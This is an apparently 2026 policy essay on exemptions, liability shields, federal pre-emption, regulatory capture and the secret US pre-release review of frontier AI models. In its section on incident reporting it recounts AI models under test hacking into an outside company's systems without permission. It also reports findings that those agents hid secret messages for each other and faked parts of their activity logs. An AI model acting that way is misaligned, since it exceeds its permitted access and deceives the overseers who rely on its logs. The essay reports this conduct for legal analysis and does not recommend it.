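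Civil-society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, opposed these blanket exclusions because they feared that a government could escape every safeguard by labeling a surveillance program a matter of national security. EU case law gave them some support. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telephone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable.

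Governments reply that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, that the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defense, and that the laws of war and human rights law still apply. The first two points are reasons for the EU and the Council of Europe not to write the rules, but they are not evidence that another institution has. The law that still applies is often very general about risks peculiar to AI, such as a targeting system that performs worse in the field than in testing.

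SB 53 makes two exceptions for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from the federal government's lawful activity. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer, according to a clause quoted in the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The drafters had good reason for these exceptions, because American states have little power to regulate federal operations. But the contract exception also benefits the developer. If an agency's contract required secrecy about a model's dangerous abilities, the company could have grounds to withhold information from California that a rival without such a contract must report.

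### Exemption by definition

A law can also exclude a danger through its definitions, without an explicit exemption. In 2026, models being tested at several frontier developers accessed outside organizations' computer systems without permission. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

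Developers must report only a "critical safety incident", which the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, limits to four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

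Nobody died or was hurt, which rules out the first three. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether the fourth could cover the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the models had clearly deceived OpenAI, because the models might just have used every available means to finish a task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in a closed environment and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. The last condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that define a catastrophic risk.

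They wrote in July. In late August, according to Mission Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Those findings, which came out after Snow had given the state's view, make deception much easier to show. The case now depends mostly on whether the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model concealing its activity while it breaks into another company is decent evidence that it did, though no court has ruled on what "materially greater risk" means.

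California's July 2025 draft would have required developers to report the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. An amendment of 5 September added the requirement of injury or death, the San Francisco Public Press reported. The senator's office said the late changes came out of talks with the governor's staff, technology companies, safety experts and others, but would not explain the individual edits. At that point, New York's bill covered incidents that merely showed an increased risk of critical harm, but the final New York and Illinois laws use California's definition.

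The law's yearly review does not address the problem either. A spokeswoman for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the law requires the Department of Technology to review only its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not its definition of a "critical safety incident".

The proposals to fix the gap differ in scope. As Constantin quotes it, OpenAI's proposal covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it would miss a model that stole its own weights without affecting anyone else. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm, and would let an agency adjust the list as people learn which events matter.

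Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But a governor's order cannot change a definition in a statute. AB 1, introduced on 7 December, would do the most to fix the law. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it would extend reporting to incidents like the summer's and cut the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. It would also require developers to assess their models before using them internally, and define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research, which would include Tarn.

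### A test for any carve-out

A useful test of an exemption is whether the reason for it addresses the risk behind the rule. It does if it shows that the exempt cases are less dangerous or that another safeguard already covers them. Concerns about cost, competition or jurisdiction may be sincere, but an exemption based on them may leave the risk unchanged.

| Carve-out | Does the reason apply to the risk? | What would fit better |
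|---|---|---|
| EU relief for small firms | Mostly, since small firms usually reach fewer people | Full duties for a small firm whose product reaches millions |
| SB 53's revenue line | No, because revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do | A spending line, as in AB 1 |
| EU open-source exemption | Yes, since publication replaces some of the paperwork and systemic-risk models stay covered | Published test results as well |
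| US exclusion of open models | No, since release is irreversible | Review before release, with no controls afterwards |
| EU exclusion of pre-market research | Only while an experiment stays inside the lab | The Council of Europe's "unless" clause |
| Extra time for older models | For record-keeping, but not for safety testing | An earlier deadline for testing |
| Military and national security | Only where other law supplies real safeguards | Published equivalent rules |
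| SB 53's harm requirement | Nobody has published a reason | Reports of theft and loss of control without injury |

An exemption that fails this test may still be worth having, because protection costs money and some of it is wasted. But the people it leaves unprotected bear more risk so that somebody else can save money, and by Gowder's standard they are owed a reason they could accept. The size of the saving matters a great deal to them. The saving from SB 53's harm requirement is tiny, because an incident report needs to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

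## Advantages granted to frontier developers, and the charge of regulatory capture

Besides exempting some companies, a law can help the developers it still covers. It can limit lawsuits against developers that publish safety plans, replace strict state laws with a milder federal one, or impose costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. Developers are more likely to get such provisions if they help write the law. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage.

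### Shields from lawsuits

A liability shield blocks some claims for compensation, usually against companies that meet a set standard. Ball (2025) proposes one for AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or loss) when customers misuse their models. Ball, who also co-wrote the case for regulating companies instead of models, thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, so he wants several private bodies to try different methods.

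Such a shield would be worth more to a large company even if any company could get one. Suppose certification costs $5 million a year regardless of size. A leading lab that expects to pay $50 million a year in misuse claims would apply. A start-up that expects to pay $1 million would not, so people could sue the start-up over misuse but not the lab. Ball expects certifiers to compete on cost, which might produce a cheaper certificate for small firms. Either way, someone who lost their savings to a fraud committed with a certified company's AI could sue only the fraudster, who may be impossible to find.

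Legislators in at least two states have proposed liability shields for developers. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given developers certified by a private body a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. It did not become law.

The Illinois bill SB 3444 would have protected developers of models that cost more than $100 million in computation from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315.

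SB 3444 would have done badly on generality, because a small developer whose model caused the same disaster would have stayed fully liable, although the usual argument for size thresholds is that small firms need more relief. Supporters would also have had to justify the shield to the disaster's victims, who would have gained very little from a report on a website.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, opposed "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms. In a provision-by-provision critique with the same title, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint leaves open whether following the rules would be a full defence in court or only evidence of care. Anthropic's June framework is firmer, stating that compliance should not bring immunity or even a presumption against liability.

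The main federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers to assess their safety measures, and it would limit the verifiers' liability. People could sue a verifier over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. A verifier that followed the rules could not, as a matter of law, be found to have committed willful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of the term from the statute that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs from liability.

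Without some protection, few auditors might accept work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But the immunity also removes a reason to be careful, which the bill relies on the threat of losing a license to replace. Developers would benefit indirectly from cheaper audits but could still be sued under ordinary state law.

### Four federal proposals

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. President Trump demanded a single federal standard for AI in November 2025 and signed an order in December to promote one, according to WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favors free enterprise. There is also a public-interest case for a single standard. A commentary in Lawfare observes that labs don't run separate training for each state, so a state that regulates training changes the product for the whole country. That is a good argument against state rules on how to train a model, but a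 weaker one against laws like California's SB 53, because publishing a safety framework doesn't change the model that people use in other states.

The four main proposals of 2026 came from two companies and a group of legislators. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, and Anthropic published its framework eight days later. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members of each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 16 October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

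| Proposal | What it asks of developers | Who could stop a dangerous model | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Published frameworks, yearly audits, federal tests of the most capable models | Nobody but the developer | Federal law overrides state laws on the same risks |
| Anthropic's framework | Published frameworks, risk reports every six months, independent evaluators | An agency or a court, with several options | Federal law overrides state laws only if it is at least as strong as the framework |
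| FRONTIER Act | Three tiers of duties, up to ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier | The commerce secretary, by temporary order | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators who register with the government but need no license | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | Much the same, and states could not suspend models |

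Under the approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states test rules, Congress copies them, and the federal version then replaces the state rules. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's account of the idea, presents the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a common baseline. The blueprint adds compulsory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which could only recommend changes. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the tests would bind companies least when the center was busiest.

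The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size. Every developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The verifiers are for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Because it has no sales, Tarn, the invented lab with $3 billion from investors, would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

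The bill's pre-emption clause covers far more companies than its duties do. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the clause targets SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but the clause protects every company that builds an AI model. Halden, the invented lab whose excellent model took only 6 × 10^25 operations, would owe nothing under the federal law, and no state could make it disclose, audit or report on catastrophic risks. Officials could raise the thresholds but never lower them, although they must consider gains in efficiency, which make smaller training runs more dangerous. The bill would therefore most benefit capable developers just below its thresholds.

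Khan also warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, nobody will be regulating the risk in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act has this problem because it gives large developers at least a year to publish frameworks but does not delay pre-emption to match. Roll Call reported that the June draft that preceded it would have suspended state laws for three years. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. LawAI considered the June draft the best federal attempt so far, but opposed passing it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

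The federal bill is stricter on incident reports, though, than the laws it would replace. It requires reports of stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the escape of OpenAI's models in July. Anthropic's framework drops the injury requirement for theft but keeps it for loss of control. OpenAI's blueprint asked for reports only on deployed models, which would have left out the incident in OpenAI's own testing a few weeks later.

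### Protection from the government

The FRONTIER Act also gives developers a protection that no other industry's safety law had provided, by allowing the federal government only one legal route for restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final order for 90 days, renewable on fresh findings. Each order would have to describe the danger and set conditions for lifting the restriction. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Any other federal action on the same ground, even by the president, would be unenforceable.

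Under the bill, Anthropic would have received written reasons for June's unexplained export controls. The courts would still have been little help, because the controls lasted only 18 days and, except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. An official could also avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as ordinary trade policy, though a company could argue that catastrophic risk was the real one.

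These protections are not a privilege in the usual sense, because only frontier developers could receive such orders and so only they need a way to contest them.

Anthropic's draft went much further in the same direction. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and that no other agency or official could suspend one. Hashim adds that the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

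The draft also let evaluators certify themselves. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Ball's proposal for competing certifiers carries the same risk, so he included safeguards against it. The FRONTIER Act's licensing system is meant to prevent it, and Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, welcomed the bill because of that system.

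Some of the draft follows from Anthropic's framework, which listed court enforcement among several possible checks on an overbearing agency, but the rule against state suspensions does not. In June the company had said that federal law should leave state legal claims alone and that courts should read any pre-emption narrowly. After the leak, its head of federal affairs said the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

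Hashim thinks the bill shows a company protecting itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. That is a fair reading, but the company had good reason to fear arbitrary treatment after the Pentagon tried to cut it, Anthropic, off from all Pentagon contractors. A rule against arbitrary orders also protects the public. But the draft mistakenly made well-founded orders almost as hard to get as arbitrary ones.

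The episode is also an example of how companies come to write legislation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for legal text reflecting the company's approach, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said that he had not read the resulting text and that his team had gone beyond its task.

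### Do the rules serve the companies that shaped them?

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Critics of frontier AI laws similarly argue that large developers shape rules that raise rivals' costs by more than their own, and so benefit at everyone else's expense.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He blamed the company for state laws that he said hurt start-ups. A month later, a draft of Trump's order on state laws used nearly the same words, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*.

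Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the charge of regulatory capture in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023). He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists because they objected to drinking and the bootleggers because they wanted the legal sellers closed. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals.

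Andreessen Horowitz, a leading critic of incumbents, has a financial interest in how AI is regulated because it invests in start-ups and in developers of open models, such as Mistral, that strict rules could burden. It has also invested in OpenAI, one of those incumbents, and in 2025 it joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in funding Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws.

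Large developers plainly shape the rules. Anthropic says it advocated for laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and for the EU's Code of Practice. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing policy by setting its agenda, 13 by advocacy, 10 by influencing academics, and nine by controlling information. The interviews cannot measure how much any law changed as a result, but they suggest that informed observers worried mainly that companies would get weak rules, lopsided rules or none at all, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

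The claim about rivals' costs is much weaker. Suppose, as before, that a safety framework costs $3 million a year. That would be 15% of revenue for Pennick, the invented start-up, but neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would require Pennick to write one. A company just above SB 53's $500 million line would pay 0.6% of its revenue. A company that barely qualified as large under the FRONTIER Act would average about $333 million a year in AI spending, so the framework would add less than 1% to that spending. Khan calls audits and tests a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier. At these prices, compliance would cost little compared with a training run of over $100 million, though stricter rules would raise the cost.

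One clause in OpenAI's blueprint would stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that lack a recognized safety evaluation. This is a sensible precaution for a government, but established labs already have evaluation agreements with the federal center, so the clause might hurt newer rivals more. If evaluators were scarce, a newcomer could lose government customers while it waited for a test.

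The largest developers have also opposed several of these laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, and OpenAI opposed SB 53. This is evidence against the simple version of the regulatory capture argument, since companies rarely oppose a rule that protects them from competition. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company can oppose a strict law and then profit from a weakened one.

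A rule that helps large developers could still help the public more. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss therefore set a higher standard for proving capture, which requires evidence that an industry deliberately acted to move regulation away from the public interest. The best candidates in frontier AI are New York's dropped audit requirement and the injury requirement added to SB 53's incident reports, since industry had some influence on the talks before both changes. Neither case is conclusive, because the governors' offices had their own reasons to prefer milder laws, but both fit the fears of Wei's experts better than Sacks's theory.

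Defenders of industry involvement often argue that most of the expertise is inside the labs. Khan accepts that regulators will need some of it, but recommends publishing the test methods, having independent experts check them, and leaving the final wording to the public body. She adds that because there are only about five leading labs, the government could test their models itself instead of building a private auditing industry. Her main worry is who designs the tests. OpenAI wants federal officials to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Whoever defines that measure largely decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral statute could enforce the industry's preferences without anyone noticing.

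### Regulating only part of an industry

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, argued that a gap between covered and uncovered firms, which the capture argument treats as the problem, can help. When a regulator covers a whole industry, all the firms gain from the same soft rule, and nobody in the market has a reason to complain. If it covers only some firms, the others provide a comparison. A foolish rule drives customers to the unregulated firms, which makes the harm visible, and customers can also leave if a captured regulator lets a regulated company overcharge. American telephone regulators followed a similar pattern until 1995, controlling AT&T's long-distance business much more tightly than its smaller competitors'.

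The theory was mainly about prices and quality, which customers notice. For frontier AI it works fairly well as a check on overregulation, because customers can often switch to a smaller developer or an open model. Start-ups and their investors also have the money and motive to object if large developers seek favors. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, asked start-ups where to set the size thresholds.

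It works badly as a check on rules that are too weak. Most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers to the company that caused it, and customers have little reason to leave a provider because it didn't test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Smaller rivals also gain little by demanding better tests, especially if they expect to cross the threshold themselves. The uncovered companies also can't serve as a safe comparison if they can build equally dangerous models, as Halden can.

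Advantages reserved for covered companies would weaken the theory further. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, regulated firms would rather be free of the rules. A shield like the one in SB 3444 would make coverage valuable, giving covered companies a reason to keep others out.

Ayres and Braithwaite's second remedy for capture was to give public-interest groups the regulator's information and the right to sue. The FRONTIER Act gives a similar role to state attorneys general, who could opt in to receive reports and seek penalties. But if the US attorney general sued a very large developer first, no state could sue over the same violations while that case continued. If a state sued first, a federal suit would put the state's case on hold, and a binding federal result would end it. A federal administration friendly to a developer could therefore protect it by suing it and settling cheaply.

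## Published rules and official practice: the US review of new models in 2026

Thresholds, exemptions and advantages matter only to the extent that officials apply the rules containing them. For frontier AI, the best evidence about official practice comes from the voluntary US federal review of new models, which was set up by an order in June 2026. Within a month of the order, OpenAI had held back a model at officials' request, and in the autumn the government was still refusing to publish the review's detailed rules.

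### Congruence, publicity and discretion

Fuller's King Rex finally had a workable code in his last attempt at reform, but he judged the cases himself and his judgments bore no visible relation to it. Fuller described this as a failure of congruence "between the rules as announced and their actual administration". He thought congruence the most complex of his eight principles because it can fail in so many ways. Officials may misread a rule, or the rule may be hard to find. They may be corrupt, prejudiced, indifferent or stupid, want personal power, or not understand what it takes to keep a legal system sound. Several of these causes involve no bad faith, so a gap between rule and practice doesn't prove that anyone meant to abuse power.

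Publicity is a separate principle, because a state can ignore a law it has published and an agency can follow a secret manual exactly. In an earlier attempt, Rex decided cases by a code that he kept as a state secret, and his subjects resented being judged by rules they could not read. Fuller accepted that few citizens read the laws that bind them, but he still wanted governments to publish those laws, partly so that people could criticize them and partly because officials can disregard a secret law without anyone noticing.

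Officials can also treat cases differently without any failure of congruence, because many rules leave them a choice. If a rule lets officials keep a model for "up to 30 days", they comply whether they take five days or thirty. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American administrative lawyer, argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that governments need discretion but that officials should narrow it themselves by publishing their standards and the reasons for their decisions. Officials who have a choice but no standards strain Fuller's principle of generality rather than congruence.

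### What the order asks of developers

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to complete two tasks.

Officials had to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

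They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners". These organizations would receive a covered model before everyone else so that they could, for example, fix weaknesses in a power grid's software before hackers have the same tool.

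The order counts the 30-day window back from a model's release "to other trusted partners", although press accounts usually count it back from public release. The order also sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before the public does. A developer that took full part could therefore wait 30 days plus the length of the partner stage before releasing a model publicly. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days' access, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

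Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads this as ruling out an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration, although it notes that a government benchmark is what a mandatory scheme would need. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that Trump could not have imposed licensing by order anyway, because he cited no statute that would allow it and courts would quickly have stopped him.

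The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Most executive orders include such a clause, but here it means a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept a model for 50 days.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

Officials began choosing who could use new models well before the framework existed. The Commerce Department's June export controls had taken two Anthropic models off the market. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), signed by five Democratic senators, describes how the department and Anthropic then negotiated in private. It also reports that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a defined set of trusted partners on 26 June, four days before the controls ended. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a nonprofit's lawsuit for government records, notes that nobody has published these partners'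 names or the criteria for choosing them.

On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for roughly 20 partners that the government had approved. The Next Web (2026) called it the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who began a post with "Bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

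Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release, and the model reached the public the next day. The restriction had lasted 13 days, less than half the 30 days the order allows for government access alone. Later that month, Google said it had let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

Government records show that officials kept clearing partners through the summer. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index of the withheld documents that the government had to give Protect Democracy. The index includes 28 messages to AI labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. The government says it derived the partner lists from confidential customer lists that the labs submitted,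 so it seems that the labs propose customers and officials decide which to clear.

Clearing partners is consistent with the order, under which developers "collaborate" with the government to select them. But the order gives no basis for the selection beyond the aims of secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Suppose that two rival security firms both buy from OpenAI and officials clear only one. For 13 days, only the cleared firm can use the new model to find flaws in its clients' software, and the other has no way to learn why it was excluded or to show that the decision was a mistake. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party, imagines officials giving early access to the Republican National Committee in an election year and denying it to the Democrats. Nobody has reported anything like this, but no published rule would prevent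 it.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that an official refused to describe the final version. The official said some things might be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

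Officials went through the document with companies the next day, but it is uncertain exactly who attended. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a variety of smaller companies were present. Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, counts more than ten firms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

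Outsiders know the framework's contents from people who attended the briefings. Axios' sources said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk, the two conditions that bring a closed model under review. Officials from various agencies conduct the review, with no single office in charge, and they want to review models that are nearly ready for release.

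The sources also said that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would have to stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, taking part would disrupt the developer's work, because labs use their unreleased models to write code and run experiments. But the order also calls for protection against insider risk while the government has access, and a limit on federal employees would fit that requirement better. The two readings would place very different burdens on a company, and only people with the document can say which is right.

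Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan that they feared the scheme would steer customers toward "government-approved" closed models. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a concern that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they would not know what they were volunteering for. According to the same article, officials did not plan to publish the framework but had told companies that they would hold a public event to promote it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favors the big companies that have read the rules.

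The review itself poses little risk to most small labs, because their models are not capable enough to be covered. A fast-improving small lab has more at stake, because it has to guess when it will cross the threshold, how long its launch might take and what security it must build, while its largest rivals know all this and helped edit the draft. The labs that were not briefed are also customers who may want early access to other companies' models.

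Several groups have since tried to get the text. Protect Democracy requested it on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies, and sued on 1 September. Later that month, Semafor reported, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the text. The government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly".

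The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government withheld all the remaining documents, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government says it cannot release even in part. The framework was still secret in early November, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

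### The case for secrecy

The administration has a good reason to keep the tests secret. A published hacking benchmark would show criminals and foreign governments which abilities American officials consider most dangerous, and perhaps which kinds of system they consider weakest. Developers could also train their models to score just below the threshold. The critics mostly accept this. Protect Democracy says it wants only the framework's text, the terms of taking part, the participants' names, and the process and criteria for granting access, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

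There are also reasons to keep the partner lists secret. The names come from customer lists, which businesses normally protect, and a list of organizations holding a powerful hacking tool would interest anyone who wanted to steal it. But these reasons don't apply to the criteria.

The case for keeping the framework secret is much weaker. The government relies mainly on an exemption for national security secrets, and warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That exemption covers only properly classified information. The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, and in August a White House official defended the refusal to publish in terms that implied the framework was unclassified. That defense is hard to reconcile with the exemption claim unless officials later classified all or part of the framework.

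The government also relies on an exemption for internal deliberations and presidential communications. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that agencies cannot use the deliberations exemption to hide a policy they have actually adopted. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, made a similar point to the Daily Signal, calling final decisions like this one "textbook public records". The government could answer that a voluntary framework is not a binding policy. That answer works only as long as companies can decline in practice, so the case for secrecy weakens as the framework comes to operate more like law.

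Another problem with secrecy is that officials can change an unpublished rule without telling anyone. The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. Developers of open models have never seen the document and might learn of any extension only from another leak.

### Whether the review is licensing in all but name

Officials deny that they approve releases. When the order came out, the White House posted that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted by the law firm King & Spalding). It kept to voluntary arrangements in late September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point safety pledge at a meeting with Trump. Duball calls the result a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally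 binding' safety commitments*.

Critics with different politics think the word "voluntary" is misleading. An AI executive told Politico that the restrictions on OpenAI amounted to "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the scheme de facto licensing and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. Saif Khan, who advised that administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao the scheme was "soft compliance", in which companies cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk in a model.

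A licensing law forbids an activity until an official permits it, and punishes anyone who proceeds without permission. The federal review has no such prohibition. As far as anyone outside knows, OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But two weeks earlier it had seen the Commerce Department give Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that took Anthropic's best models offline worldwide, so officials did not need to threaten OpenAI.

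American courts have dealt with this kind of pressure before. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to a book distributor listing titles it considered unfit for young people, thanked him for his cooperation, and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. The state argued that the commission only gave advice and had no power to punish anyone. The Supreme Court saw that in practice the distributor had stopped selling the books, and held that the system was unconstitutional censorship. The precedent is an imperfect fit because it concerned books, and courts have not settled how far releasing an AI model counts as speech. Also, nobody has published a message in which officials threatened OpenAI.

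Companies may have reasons of their own to cooperate. Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model in April, before there was any order. Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That is a weaker motive than fear, and government contractors in every industry share it. The best evidence would be a company that declined a request and suffered nothing for it, but no developer is publicly known to have declined one.

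On balance, the critics are right about GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted an open launch, gave it up because officials asked, and widened access once the officials agreed. It is harder to tell whether the critics are right about later models, though the 28 messages about partners suggest that officials still had a say in who used new models as late as September. In one way the review was worse than licensing, because a licensing statute would normally tell companies what they must prove, when they will get an answer and where they can appeal.

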